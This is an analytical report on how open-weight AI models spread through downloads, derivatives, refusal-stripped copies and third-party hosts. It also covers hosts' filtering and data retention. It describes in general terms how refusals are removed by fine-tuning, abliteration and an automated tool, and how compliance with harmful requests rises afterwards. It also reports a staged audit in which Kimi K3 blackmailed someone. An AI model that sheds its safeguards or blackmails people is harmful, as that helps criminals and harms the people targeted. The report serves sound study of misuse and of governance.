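with the comparison made at the same number of days after release. If a large model has 200,000 downloads after a month, and the median for the ten leading models of its class was 400,000 at that age, it scores 0.5. A score of 1 means that it is on course to join the ten. Moonshot's next model, K2.5, showed very strong uptake on this measure in the spring of 2026, so the company's earlier result was not due to some permanent reluctance to use its models.

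K2 Thinking wasn't an isolated case. The Interconnects newsletter post *8 plots that explain the state of open models* describes uptake of the newer Chinese developers of 2025, including Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax, as "actually quite limited". Anyone could download these companies' weights, but for a time people mostly used other models. K2 Thinking may be close to a case where anyone can get the file but few people share work on it, though a download ratio can't establish that. People may also have used it through rented access, which these counts don't include.

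### Errors in the counts

Automated downloads inflate the numbers. The vLLM serving engine, for example, automatically fetches a small Meta model, OPT-125M, whenever its developers run certain tests, and hardly anyone uses that model for anything else. Under the limit of one download per user per day, a program that fetches the same file 50 times in an afternoon adds only one download, but a program that fetches it every night adds 365 a year. AI coding agents may be making this worse. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a short news item on Hugging Face's August report, lists them as an emerging source of traffic.

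To limit the effect of automated downloads, Longpre and colleagues count a download only if the model is less than a year old. They assume that automated systems keep requesting old models long after people have stopped using them. The revised version of *Economies of Open Intelligence* repeats the analysis with a six-month limit and with no limit. The main trends held with the six-month limit, but removing the limit brought back many old text classifiers. The filter also excludes real use of older models, including any that a criminal set up two years ago and still uses.

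Repackaging and copying also inflate derivative counts. A redistributor can convert one model to several levels of compression and publish each as a separate entry, and others can then publish the same conversions. Exact duplicates, like Liu's copy of an earlier Kimi model, can also enter the count if the uploader names a parent. A few active accounts can therefore produce a large share of the entries in a model's family without giving anyone a new ability.

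Redistributed copies can also obscure which developer's model a derivative came from. The redistributor Unsloth is the third-largest source of derivatives in Hugging Face's August count, apparently ahead of Meta. People fine-tune Unsloth's convenient builds and name Unsloth as the parent, although the capability came from Alibaba or another developer. Unless the analyst traces these derivatives back to the original model, the developer's total comes out too low and the redistributor looks like a major source of models.

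Other errors make the spread look smaller than it is. Uploaders don't have to name the model theirs was derived from, and those who want to conceal its origin have a reason not to. Private derivatives aren't counted. A company that downloads a model once and copies it to 1,000 laptops adds only one download. Hugging Face's count also excludes downloads from Ollama's own collection, from ModelScope and over BitTorrent.

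The omission of deleted models is a more serious gap. Both studies started from the models that were public when the researchers collected their data, so they miss any model that Hugging Face or its uploader had already removed, along with its downloads. Leaked and deliberately harmful models seem especially likely to be removed, so the historical record is probably least complete for the models that matter most to a study of misuse.

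If automated traffic and duplicates affect two models of the same age in roughly the same way, they partly cancel out when the models are compared, and a tenfold difference like the one between K2 Thinking and R1 is too large for noise to explain. Absolute totals are much less reliable. Better comparisons may come from the daily dashboard that Interconnects launched in August 2026. Interconnects' *Introducing our Artifacts Hub and Adoption Dashboard* describes an accompanying hub of model pages that combines Hugging Face data with figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to hosted models. Longpre and colleagues had rejected OpenRouter as a general measure because it offers a limited selection and attracts users of models that have no other paid access.

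### From a derivative count to usable capability

The first few derivatives do far more to spread a capability than the rest. One good 4-bit conversion can make a mid-sized model usable by everyone with a gaming card, while the next hundred offer more choice but add hardly any new users. A model family with 50 derivatives could therefore have spread the same capability to almost the same people as one with 5,000. The number of days between release and the first conversion that works on common hardware would measure amplification better than the total number of derivatives, and researchers could work it out for many models from the upload dates.

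Popularity is a cause of derivatives as well as a result. People prefer to work on a model that is already easy to run and widely discussed, so a large family partly reflects earlier success. To estimate what the shared work itself contributed, researchers would need to compare the uptake of similar models that differed in how soon someone converted them. Neither of the two large studies makes this comparison.

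Most of the activity involves models of modest ability. The median downloaded model had 406 million parameters in 2025, not much more than the 326 million of 2023, and a model of that size takes up less than 1 GB at 16 bits. The mean in 2025 was far higher, at 20.8 billion, because of a few very large models. A count of Qwen derivatives also mixes models that fit on a phone with models that need a server, and the harm they can do is very different.

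For the largest models, the number of separate accounts that publish real fine-tunes also gives a rough minimum for the number of capable holders willing to work in public. Fine-tuning a trillion-parameter model takes expensive machines and some expertise, so anyone who publishes a real fine-tune of one must have both or be able to rent them. A state or criminal group with the same abilities would probably not be counted, because it has little reason to upload anything.

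A total also doesn't distinguish derivatives by purpose. A model fine-tuned to write recipes and a copy with its refusals removed each count as one derivative, though only the second makes a harmful capability easier to use.

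## Models with their refusals removed: who makes, repackages and uses them

People made some of the derivatives on Hugging Face because the original model refused certain requests. Anyone with the weights can train the model on examples of compliance until it rarely refuses. They can also edit the weights directly to suppress refusals, a method called abliteration, or merge the model with one whose refusals have already been removed. Users want these models for erotica, security research, a chatbot that doesn't lecture them, and sometimes crime.

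Money hasn't been the main obstacle to removing a model's refusals for some time. Sokhansanj's *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) cites a team that stripped most of the safeguards from a 70-billion-parameter model for under $200. Expertise was a bigger obstacle until late 2025, when a programmer released a free tool that automates the whole process. The process can take as little as a few minutes, according to NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that removing refusals once took a senior data scientist at a leading lab, and that anyone with a $400 laptop can now do it. He may be overstating the change a little, since a laptop at that price can hold only a small model and his company sells safety testing.

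The new tool is general-purpose and might work even on a stolen model, so only the published copies with their refusals removed count as amplifying a particular release.

### Who strips models and who repackages them

The most recent survey of these models is *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by the AI security company 10a Labs. The company searched Hugging Face for 55 terms that tend to accompany such models, including Chinese and Japanese ones, and collected everything published by 15 prolific accounts. This produced 17,727 candidates. It then used OpenAI's GPT-5 to classify each one as an original uncensored model, a compressed copy, a merge, a harmful dataset or a false positive. About 30% were false positives. The other 12,360 were 3,471 originals, 8,164 compressed copies, 547 merges and 178 datasets, all published between January 2024 and early March 2026.

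No human checked GPT-5's sorting, and 10a Labs didn't estimate the error rate. The company also doesn't report running any of the models, so an "original" is best understood as a model that somebody presents as uncensored.

Producers, who remove the refusals, are mostly different people from the redistributors, who compress the resulting models. The survey found at least 1,055 producers and 1,011 redistributors, and only 24% of the producers also repackaged models. Most producers (61%) published only one uncensored model. Redistribution is far more concentrated, with three accounts making 52% of the compressed copies (36%, 11% and 4%). The operator of the smallest of these accounts claims to be part of the largest one's team, so two operations may have made about half of the copies.

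The largest redistributor takes requests, and its request page has about 3,000 discussions. Someone who can't compress a model with its refusals removed can ask a stranger to do it, and everyone else gets the file too. This is a very direct example of the ecosystem helping capability spread, although the compression software is public and the person asking might have learned to use it.

It isn't clear how far these accounts specialise in uncensored models. 10a Labs reports that such models make up 80% of the largest account's output and 6% of the smallest's. These percentages may be unreliable, because the smallest account has 364 uncensored copies among more than 26,000 models, which is 1.4%. At least some redistributors seem to convert whatever is popular, including uncensored models.

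Each original has 2.4 compressed copies on average. One producer raises that average because other accounts made roughly 1,800 copies of its 192 originals, or more than nine each. Without that producer, the average is about 1.9. Many of the remaining originals may have no copies, since the survey doesn't show how the copies are spread among them.

### Output after automation

Producers published about 89 originals a month in the 22 months before the automated tool appeared, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. They used the tool for 132 originals in November 2025, more than half of that month's total, and for 54% of originals in early 2026. The number of producers grew from about 640 to more than 1,055. About 49% of the tool's users stopped after one model, compared with 69% to 75% of people who used fine-tuning.

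The tool probably explains much of the increase, but not necessarily all of it. If it accounted for 54% of 338 models a month, people were still making about 155 a month in other ways, well above the earlier average of 89. Some of those 155 may also have been made with the tool, because 21% of all the originals aren't labelled with the method used. The earlier average also covers nearly two years, so it doesn't show how many models people were making each month just before the tool came out.

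A fourfold rise in output doesn't mean that capability spread fourfold, because, as with other derivatives, several hundred more models of the same size added little for anyone who already had a good one. Producers concentrate on models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, which run on a decent laptop, and they work on whichever families are popular. Chinese models rose from 1% of new uncensored repositories in early 2024 to 55% in the second quarter of 2025, mostly because Qwen was popular.

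### Why three counts of the same thing differ

Two earlier studies counted uncensored models on Hugging Face, and their totals don't match the survey's. Sokhansanj searched names, tags and model cards for terms such as "uncensored" and found 8,608 repositories (a repository is a model's page and its files). Together they had been downloaded 43.1 million times, not much more than the 38.4 million for one ordinary Qwen model. The search terms also included "roleplay", so the total may include models that were trained to play characters, with no attempt to remove refusals.

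Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, instead traced what each model was derived from. They collected 17,104 models and their training datasets, and linked each one to its sources. They labelled some by hand, then trained a neural network to classify the rest from their descriptions and the models and datasets linked to them. The network could therefore flag a model with no useful description if its parent model was uncensored or its training data was known to be toxic. It flagged 11,598 models as uncensored.

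| | Lin and colleagues | Sokhansanj | 10a Labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data collected up to | July 2025 | September 2025 | March 2026 |
| Main method | links to known models and datasets | search terms | search terms, then an AI classifier |
| Total | 11,598 | 8,608 | 12,360 |
| Compressed copies | 8,647 | at least 4,609 | 8,164 |
| Everything else | 2,951 | at most 3,999 | 4,196 |

Lin and colleagues define an uncensored model as one without proper safeguards, whether or not anyone removed them. This definition includes ordinary base models, which have been through most of their training but have not learned to refuse. The most downloaded model on their list is the unmodified Mistral-7B-v0.1, with nearly 20 million downloads. Seven of their ten most downloaded models are ordinary releases from Mistral AI and the research group EleutherAI. Based on the study's averages, those seven account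 for about 40% of all the downloads it counted.

This definition makes sense for counting the models that will answer a harmful request, because a criminal doesn't care why a model fails to refuse. But it greatly overstates the popularity of models whose refusals were removed by outsiders, because outsiders removed nothing in those seven cases.

Without the compressed copies, the three totals are much closer, at roughly 3,000 to 4,200. Part of that agreement is coincidence, because 10a Labs left out everything published before 2024, and more than 1,500 of its originals appeared after the other two studies had stopped collecting. The only robust finding is that at least half of the uncensored repositories are repackaged versions of other models.

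NPR reported in May 2026 that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models labelled as abliterated, up from about 600 in 2024. That is about half the total in 10a Labs' survey, which includes many models that were modified by other methods or don't carry the label.

### What stripped models will answer

To find out whether the labels mean anything, Sokhansanj gave 50 unsafe requests to 20 modified models and five unmodified ones. GPT-5 judged the answers, and it agreed with Sokhansanj's own verdict on whether a model had complied in 99.7% of a sample of 300. The unmodified models complied with 19.2% of requests and the modified ones with 80.0%, counting partial compliance in both cases. (10a Labs quotes 74.1% for the modified models, from an earlier draft.)

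The gap is large enough to hold despite some weaknesses in the comparison. One of the five unmodified models, a small DeepSeek derivative, complied with 39% of requests, and the other four averaged about 14%. Most of the 20 modified models had no matching original in the test. Some requests asked for drug synthesis or phishing scripts, but others broke only Chinese rules, such as a request for a poem praising Tibetan independence. A compliance rate of 80% therefore doesn't measure how often a model would help with weapons.

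Lin and colleagues ran a larger test, with 106 models, and a better-matched one, because they compared uncensored models with the models they came from. They sampled 12 models for each method of production and used 55 harmful questions. Abliteration raised the share of answers without a refusal from 12.5% to 68.0%, and further training raised it from 20.6% to 77.6%. Compression made little difference, with a share of 68.1% for the compressed copies and 71.9% for the models they were made from. This supports part of 10a Labs' argument about redistribution, because a copy that runs on a laptop seems to answer harmful questions nearly as often as the original. The results also mean that many models labelled uncensored still refuse a fair number of requests.

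The only evidence on terrorism in particular comes from a pilot. Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026), a press release from a London non-profit, gives results for 27 models and almost 2,500 single questions, or roughly 90 per model. Two of the models were abliterated; one complied with 89% of requests and the other with 100%. The organisation didn't publish rates for their unmodified counterparts alongside these figures. It tested only in English, covered 26 of its 151 types of misuse, and didn't try again when a model refused.

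The intact models also didn't refuse reliably. Across all 27 models, only 57% of responses were full refusals, and another 15% began with a refusal but then supplied the content. If each model received the same number of questions, the 25 intact ones refused outright about 61% of the time. Describing the same request as research raised compliance from 17% to 42%, so a user can get more requests answered by rewording them, without modifying the weights.

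A stripped copy adds a lot if the original model refuses nearly everything. If the original complies when given a polite excuse, the copy mostly saves time and the guesswork of finding an excuse that works. Tech Against Terrorism also found that around a third of all responses offered help beyond what a web search easily turns up. It didn't give a separate figure for the two stripped models, and a model's answers may be poor even if it never refuses.

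Removing refusals can also damage a model. In Sokhansanj's test, 2.6% of the modified models' responses were nonsense and another 0.6% were errors, while the unmodified models produced neither. Sokhansanj concludes that users needn't give up capability to get compliance. That seems too strong, because a model that rarely produces nonsense may still write broken code or get its chemistry wrong. Models with their refusals removed can do measurably worse than the originals on other tasks, and removal is less certain to work on the largest models.

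Even a small failure rate matters in a long task. If a stripped model works as an agent, taking 50 steps in a row, and each step independently has a 3.2% chance of producing nonsense or an error, about four runs in five will contain at least one bad step. The user can often retry, though, and failures probably cluster in a few badly made models, so the best stripped models may be nearly as good as the originals. People also help each other by trying many stripped versions and recommending the ones that still work.

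### Copies after a takedown

Hugging Face can take down a model whose refusals have been removed, but Lin and colleagues say it does so mainly when users report one. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in November that the site had taken down one model marketed for cyberattacks. In July the site had hosted more than 6,500 models with labels such as "abliterated" or "uncensored", and many were still there.

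10a Labs argues that removing the producer's upload no longer removes the model. Other accounts may already have published compressed copies, and Ollama's collection may contain one too. Lin and colleagues searched five other platforms for their 11,598 models and found 33% of them, mostly on OpenCSG and ModelScope. That share includes ordinary base models, which those sites would presumably carry anyway.

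Many copies are known to exist, but nobody seems to have measured how many survive a takedown. 10a Labs gives the example of the second-largest redistributor, whose profile and models disappeared from Hugging Face after the company had collected its data. The company says that copies of the account's 936 compressed models persist elsewhere, but not how many copies there are. A proper test would search for each of a set of removed models a month later.

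Sokhansanj argues that fine-tuning, merging and further removal of refusals all work much worse on a compressed model. If so, taking down a full-precision original could make the model harder to build on, even if compressed copies survive and current users are unaffected.

The largest redistributors are easy to replace. If two operations make half of the copies, acting against them would affect far more files than pursuing a thousand producers, but others could take over their work. Sokhansanj describes an earlier redistributor, known as TheBloke, who converted many popular models and has since become much less active, yet others kept supplying conversions. Any crackdown would also hit ordinary models that share the same service.

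Since late 2025, the survival of these models has depended less on copies. As long as the developer's unmodified weights are available, somebody can remove the refusals again in minutes, at least for a small model. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote the removal tool, told NPR that he is working to keep it available in case platforms take down abliterated models. He considers it dangerous for a few companies to decide what a model may say, and argues that only the powerful would otherwise have unrestricted models.

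### Applications and ease of installation

10a Labs searched GitHub for programs built on uncensored models and narrowed 44,705 candidates to 1,643 that use, recommend or default to one. Of these, 37% were chatbots, 16% were cybersecurity tools and 16% were programs that process documents. The company classed 411 (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning their makers designed them for hacking, fraud, malware or content that exploits the lack of safeguards. It called the rest ambiguous.

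No program was classified as harmless, which is odd given how many of them handle documents. Lin and colleagues had two security professionals review a smaller set of 229 GitHub applications, and the reviewers judged that most had benign purposes and only 14, or 6%, offered malicious services. All 14 were for role-play or storytelling classed as "not safe for work", including a chatbot that imitates Hitler. The two studies used different definitions and samples, so the true share could lie between their figures or outside them. The human review is probably the better guide to what a typical program is for.

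10a Labs found that people created about 30 of these programs a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The growth sped up in mid-2025, several months before the surge in stripped models. The company links it to the growth of Ollama, which appears in the documentation of 43% of the programs, compared with 14% for direct downloads from Hugging Face. On this account, people build applications when a model is easy to install, and the number of models available hardly matters.

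A surge that began in November can't have caused growth that began in the summer. Supply could still have contributed, because the supply of uncensored models had been growing for years. Lin and colleagues counted 42 new ones in April 2023 and 872 in March 2025, including copies. Applications may also lag behind models, in which case the effects of the November surge would mostly come after the survey ended in March 2026.

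Better open models also came out in 2025, and programmers increasingly used AI to write code, which makes any small application quicker to produce. Ollama had been around since 2023, and 10a Labs doesn't date or measure Ollama's "maturation", so there is no clear event to compare with the timing of the growth. Deletion could also exaggerate the growth, since programs from 2024 have had longer to disappear from GitHub than programs from 2025.

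The growth figure lacks a comparison group. If the number of GitHub projects using ordinary models through Ollama also grew about fivefold, the growth would reflect the popularity of running models at home and have little to do with refusals. A better test would use the dates on which particular stripped models entered Ollama's collection to see whether applications built on them then grew faster than those built on similar models that were never added. The data for this are largely public.

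Some evidence that easy installation drives use doesn't depend on timing. One family of uncensored models powers 499 of the 1,643 programs, about 30%, and 10a Labs attributes this mainly to the family's place in Ollama's collection. The producer with the most copied models powers only 109. But the family's creator is also unusually prolific and well known, which may account for some of the use. Downloads of LM Studio's conversions also suggest that convenience matters, so the explanation is plausible but unproven.

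Sokhansanj's download figures seem to show the opposite. Quantized models made up 47.5% of the uncensored repositories but only 10.1% of downloads, so Sokhansanj concluded that users prefer full-precision models and that the quantized ones are mostly infrastructure. But the 10.1% is hard to believe. It is based on repository labels, and any model not labeled as quantized counts as full precision. The largest redistributor alone received 21.5% of all downloads, and all seven of its models in Sokhansanj's compliance test were in GGUF, the format for home computers. The figures also exclude downloads through Ollama.

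### Who uses them

Hardly anyone can see what people do with a model on their own computers, so the evidence about users is thin. NPR collected some anecdotes. Several X users said that they made pornography with abliterated models. A member of a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an uncensored model to research an attack, according to the Counter Extremism Project, a non-profit organisation. On a cybercrime forum, someone recommended the automated tool to a person who wanted an AI to make scam calls. NPR's interviewees also mentioned legitimate uses, such as security research and police simulations of terrorist attacks.

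Role-play appears to be the largest specialised use. Lin and colleagues identified 52 websites that ran uncensored models, of which 37 offered "not safe for work" role-play and 10 offered help with hacking or malicious code. Such role-play is often erotic but can also have dark or self-harm themes. One of the role-play sites, Muah.AI, had more than 14,000 active users and charged from $19.99 a month. Its two basic models were renamed, compressed copies of free uncensored ones, so this commercial service relied directly on work by producers and redistributors.

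The same team searched three underground forums and found only 32 listings that involved uncensored models. About 20 of these advertised applications. In the others, experienced users explained how to build a free alternative to the paid criminal chatbots, and one shared a ready-made script. This suggests that some criminals benefit from other people's work, including that of other criminals. The listings don't show how many succeeded, or whether the model helped them do anything they couldn't have done before.

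The benefit of a ready-made stripped copy depends on the model's size. A hobbyist can now strip a small model with the automated tool, so a ready-made copy saves perhaps an evening. With a mid-sized model, some users could not get a working stripped version any other way. The owner of a 24 GB gaming card can run a 27-billion-parameter model at 4 bits but would struggle to load the full-precision model in order to strip it, and so benefits from someone else's hardware as well as their skill.

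A tool for removing refusals, or a copy with them already removed, doesn't help an individual when the model is one of the very largest, because an individual can't run it. Either can help a company that has the machines and wants to sell access. Venice.ai has commissioned an uncensored model for its own service, and SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* describes a company that offers an uncensored version of GLM-5.3, a large Chinese model, through a web browser.

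## Hosting by companies other than the developer

Almost nobody can run Kimi K3 at home, with or without its refusals removed. Most people who use it rent access from Moonshot AI or from an inference provider that has downloaded the weights, so they need only an account and a way to pay. For the largest open models, hosting probably widens access more than any other kind of shared work. It also puts a company back between the user and the model, and that company can choose whether to monitor what the user does.

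### From a rack of machines to an account

A customer's program sends text to the provider along with a secret key that identifies the account. The provider checks the key and may filter the text. The model then produces an answer, which the provider may also filter before sending it back. The provider counts the tokens to calculate the bill and may keep a copy of the exchange.

Hosted models are cheap to use because customers share the machines. To produce a token, a server has to read billions of weights from memory, and much of that reading can serve many customers at once. The Hugging Face user who ran K3 on 16 H200s got nearly nine times as many tokens per second from 54 simultaneous requests as from one. Willison noted that on the day Moonshot released the weights, most of the seven companies offering K3 through OpenRouter charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million input tokens and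 $15 per million output tokens. At those prices, a task with 200,000 tokens of input, about the length of a long novel, and 10,000 tokens of output costs 75 cents, while the machines cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

By November, OpenRouter's page for K3, *MoonshotAI*, listed 19 providers. Input prices ranged from about $0.15 to $4.50 per million tokens, and output prices from $9.50 to $22.50. Seventeen of the providers let the model call other software, which it has to do to work as an agent. OpenRouter forwards each request to one of the hosts and switches to another if the first fails, so the customer doesn't have to choose a host.

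The open release accounts for only part of this access. Moonshot had been selling access to K3 since 16 July, 11 days before it published the weights, so people without the hardware to run the model could already use it. The blog Interconnected (not the Interconnects newsletter) reports that Moonshot was short of computing power and had to pause new sign-ups, and that some users won't send sensitive data to systems controlled by a Chinese company. Other hosts could serve these users, people who couldn't sign up, and anyone Moonshot had banned, though nobody seems to know how many people it had banned.

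### Moonshot's conditions for hosts

Moonshot AI's licence lets anyone use, modify, distribute and sell K3, but it sets a condition for large companies that offer "Model as a Service". The licence defines this as letting others use or fine-tune the model with meaningful control over the inputs, parameters or training data. Such a company needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use if it and its affiliates had more than $20 million in total revenue, not just revenue from K3, over any 12 months. Interconnected calls this limit "comically low" and expects almost every cloud platform that resells models to exceed it.

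The condition also covers derivatives, so a large host can't avoid it by offering a version of K3 with its refusals removed. But a start-up with $5 million in revenue could sell access to such a version without asking Moonshot. The licence also exempts companies that only relay requests to other hosts, which presumably includes OpenRouter.

The licence's only rule on misuse is that users obey the law. It doesn't require hosts to filter prompts, keep records or know who their customers are. The separate agreements may require more. The licence mentions "certified inference partners" but doesn't explain what certification involves. Databricks, a US data company that offers Kimi models, attaches terms that forbid customers to use the models to build competing ones or to remove proprietary notices, which protects Moonshot's business but not potential victims of misuse.

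The agreements may matter more because they give governments a way to intervene. Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official whom Interconnected cites, thinks US law might treat downloading an open model as an exempt transfer of information, which the government would struggle to prohibit. A contract with Moonshot is plainly a transaction. The Commerce Department has a rule that lets it block some transactions with companies from "foreign adversary" countries, and the government could also sanction Moonshot. Either measure could stop American companies from hosting K3. However, the officials Interconnected describes are worried about Chinese technology, and blocking a Chinese supplier is a crude way to deal with a few dangerous customers.

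### What K3 loses when it changes hosts

A new host that uses the official weights gets K3's trained refusals but not Moonshot's filter, logs or account bans. Moonshot AI's *Kimi Terms of Services* (2026) govern the services Moonshot itself provides, so they don't bind a customer of another host. The new host may add its own filter and terms, or it may add nothing.

How much protection disappears therefore depends on how much Moonshot provided. The best evidence is the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart. They published it on 23 July, when K3 was available only as a hosted service. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations or the development of exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw).

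The evaluators tested K3 on 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. It scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, the previous best open-weight model at this work. K3 never reached the most serious stage, where an attacker can run any code on the target, while the best closed models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 got to step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading US models. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, though the network had no active defenders and was deliberately built with a way through.

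On this evidence, someone who wants help with hacking gains little freedom by leaving Moonshot, because its safeguards let the work go ahead. But the evaluators don't give a refusal rate or say whether Moonshot filtered their account as it would an ordinary customer's. The assessment also doesn't compare K3's safeguards with American ones. The evaluators tested US closed models with their system-level safeguards off, to measure the models' full capabilities.

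Price isn't much of a barrier either. Each attempt at the network attack was limited to 100 million tokens. If K3 used them all, an attempt would cost $1,500 at Moonshot's price for output, or $30 at the $0.30 per million that OpenRouter lists for repeated input. An agent mostly sends the same growing history back to the model, so the actual cost is probably much closer to $30. A criminal group could pay for ten attempts and wouldn't need to own any accelerators.

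### The same model on two hosts

Giving two hosts the same model, settings and prompts would be the clearest way to measure a host's safeguards, but most published comparisons use different models. *RefusalBench* (2026), which tested 18 frontier models on biology prompts, concludes that refusals are best understood as a property of how a user reaches a model, not of the model's weights. For example, nearly all strict refusals from Anthropic's models carried a single safety-policy code. *UniSAFE* (2026), a test of models that handle both text and images, found working safety filters in the commercial systems but in none of the open models.

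*Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) came closer to isolating the host's effect. It tested K3 through Moonshot's own service, which had a filter, and through Together AI, a US inference provider that ran the official weights without one.

| | Through Moonshot | Through Together AI |
|---|---|---|
| Refused harmless requests | 70% | 4% |
| Refused harmful requests | 98% | 86.5% |
| Blackmailed someone in a staged scenario | 4% | 22–26% |
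| Reasoning before the answer | on | off |

If these refusal figures are right, the trained refusals account for most of the protection against harmful requests, and Moonshot's filter mainly blocks harmless ones. The filter seems especially strict about biology. Moonshot's service returned an empty answer to 93% of a set of biology questions that Agarwal considers benign. Together with the finding of UK AISI and CAISI, this suggests that changing hosts removes a lot of protection in biology and very little in hacking.

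However, the last row of the table shows a serious problem with the comparison. K3 reasoned before answering on Moonshot's service but not on Together's, so the filter can't explain all of the difference. Agarwal treats the Moonshot results as a lower limit on bad behaviour, not a fair comparison. Even the empty answers are ambiguous, since a reasoning model can also return nothing if it uses up its token allowance before it starts to answer. The audit's list of runs also contains different, unexplained figures for the refusal test. Agarwal published the audit four days after inviting Moonshot to respond, before the company had done so. Running K3 on both hosts with reasoning switched on would resolve much of the uncertainty and wouldn't cost much.

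### What hosts keep on record

Companies that sell access to their own closed models usually keep prompts for some time to look for abuse. Google keeps prompts sent to its Gemini models through the developer service, and the models' answers, for 55 days, according to its *Abuse monitoring* page. OpenAI also keeps abuse-monitoring logs, and customers need its approval to opt out.

Hosts of open models, by contrast, tend to advertise that they can serve customers without storing their data. Fireworks doesn't log prompts or answers for open models unless the customer opts in, according to ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, a third-party collection of companies' terms. Together's customers can apparently turn off storage in their privacy settings, according to a separate ConductAtlas entry. DeepInfra lists zero data retention among its selling points. In *Kimi K3 and Kimi K3 Fast with ZDR and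 US-based providers*, Vercel offers K3 on American servers, also with zero data retention, and recommends it to teams with compliance requirements.

OpenRouter sorts hosts into those that do not routinely store anything, those that may keep prompts only to prevent abuse, and those that keep data for a stated period and may train on it. Customers can tell OpenRouter to send their requests only to hosts that store nothing. Most people who choose this option probably have ordinary reasons, such as protecting a client's confidential documents, but a criminal can choose it just as easily.

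A host that stores no prompts can still check each one as it arrives. This will catch a request for ransomware, but probably not 50 questions about one company's network that look suspicious only when read together. Police investigating a crime may find billing records at the host but no prompts.

Resale makes it harder to know whose rules apply. Microsoft's catalogue includes K3, but its *FW-Kimi-K3* page describes the service as a "Non-Microsoft Product" that Fireworks runs, and warns that customers' data will leave Microsoft's systems. NVIDIA offers K3 as a trial service under different terms. The model is the same in each case, but different companies hold the records and can close the customer's account.

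It is less clear how carefully hosts check their customers' identities. A payment card usually links an account to the person using it, but not if the card or the account is stolen. LLMjacking gangs already trade in stolen access.

### Venice.ai

Some hosts remove safeguards on purpose. Venice.ai sells access to 144 models for text, images, video and audio, according to 10a Labs, including mainstream ones such as Claude and Gemini and others it markets as uncensored. For one of the uncensored models, Venice hired the creator of Dolphin, the most common uncensored model family in 10a Labs' GitHub survey. The creator started with Mistral Small, a French model with 24 billion parameters, then retrained it and edited its weights to suppress refusals. Venice reports that the resulting model refuses 2.2% of the time.

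Venice charges $0.20 per million input tokens for its main uncensored model and $0.50 for a role-play version. It also sells access to a small GLM model that someone modified with the free automated tool to remove its refusals. At least 77 projects on GitHub use Venice's service or the model it commissioned. They include ordinary chatbots and coding assistants, and at least one imitation of WormGPT, a chatbot for criminals.

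The commissioned model is also available to download, and redistributors have published 73 converted versions, about 30 times the average for an uncensored original. At 4 bits its weights are 12 GB, so it fits on a good gaming graphics card. Closing Venice would inconvenience people without such a card, but many others could run the model at home. Venice makes this model easier to use, whereas a company that hosted a stripped K3 would give its customers a model that almost none of them could run themselves.

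### Servers that anyone can use

Thousands of people host open models for strangers without meaning to. Ollama, a program for running models at home, by default accepts requests only from the computer it runs on. Changing one setting opens it to the internet, often with no password, so anyone who finds the machine can use the model while the machine's owner pays for the electricity.

The security company SentinelOne and Censys, which scans the internet, searched for such machines over 293 days. *Silent Brothers*, by SentinelOne's research group SentinelLABS, reports 175,108 of them in 130 countries. Fewer are available at any one time. The scans found 36% of the machines only once, and a core of about 23,000 produced most of the observations. If the scanners counted internet addresses, they may also have counted some home computers more than once, because those addresses change. *Ollama Drama*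 reports a separate search by Censys that found 10,600 open installations, of which only 1,500 answered a test question.

Most of these machines run modest models. The most common size was 8 to 14 billion parameters, and 72% of the compressed formats used 4 bits. A single format accounted for 48% of hosts, which shows that many people rely on the same few conversions. SentinelLABS identified about 5,000 capable machines that were online 87% of the time. A spammer could use those to generate a lot of text for free, but not with a model nearly as capable as K3.

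The evidence about harmful use comes from system prompts, the standing instructions that an operator gives a model. The researchers could read these for roughly a quarter of the models they saw, and judged that 7.5% of that group could enable harm, according to a Reuters report carried by Newsmax. That is about 2% of all the models, although the prompts they couldn't read may be more or less harmful. If the same shares applied to machines, about 3,300 would have such a prompt, far more than the 201 on which SentinelLABS found standard "uncensored" instructions. The broader category depends on the researchers' judgement of what a prompt might enable, not on observed use. Telling a model to ignore its safeguards also doesn't always work.

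A cloud company can shut down an open server that runs in its data centre, and the largest cloud companies host about 32% of these servers. Roughly the same share are on home and telecom networks, where there may be nobody with both the knowledge and the authority to act. SentinelLABS couldn't classify the networks of 16% to 19% of the servers.

### Duties for hosts, and the objections

Rachel Adams, who heads the Global Center on AI Governance, told Reuters that responsibility for an open model is shared once it is released. In her view, the original developer can't answer for every misuse but should anticipate foreseeable harm and supply tools to reduce it. *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models* (2026), from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, calls for the UK to clarify how its investigatory powers apply to these models before criminals routinely use them. Clearer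 powers could establish what police may demand from a host, but they wouldn't require the host to keep anything.

Governments could make hosts check the identity of heavy users, especially those who run models with the safeguards removed. They could also require hosts to keep prompts for a fixed period or screen them for a short list of severe harms.

Storing prompts reduces users' privacy and gives intruders more to steal. The intruders who broke into Fireworks in October reached some customers' datasets, and a host with months of stored conversations would have had more data at risk. Screening also affects people who mean no harm. Moonshot's filter may have blocked most of Agarwal's harmless requests. OpenAI revoked the account key that Agarwal was using for the audit, citing prohibited biological use, after the test questions had passed through its systems. A provider can therefore detect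 suspicious use and cut it off, but the user may be a safety researcher.

A customer banned by one of K3's hosts can also turn to 18 others on OpenRouter alone, and a strict rule in one country would send some business to another. A ban from one host would have little effect unless the hosts shared information about bans or OpenRouter enforced them. Even so, a regulator would have far fewer companies to deal with than if K3 ran on laptops. Hosting a model of that size takes expensive machines in a data centre, which are hard to hide.

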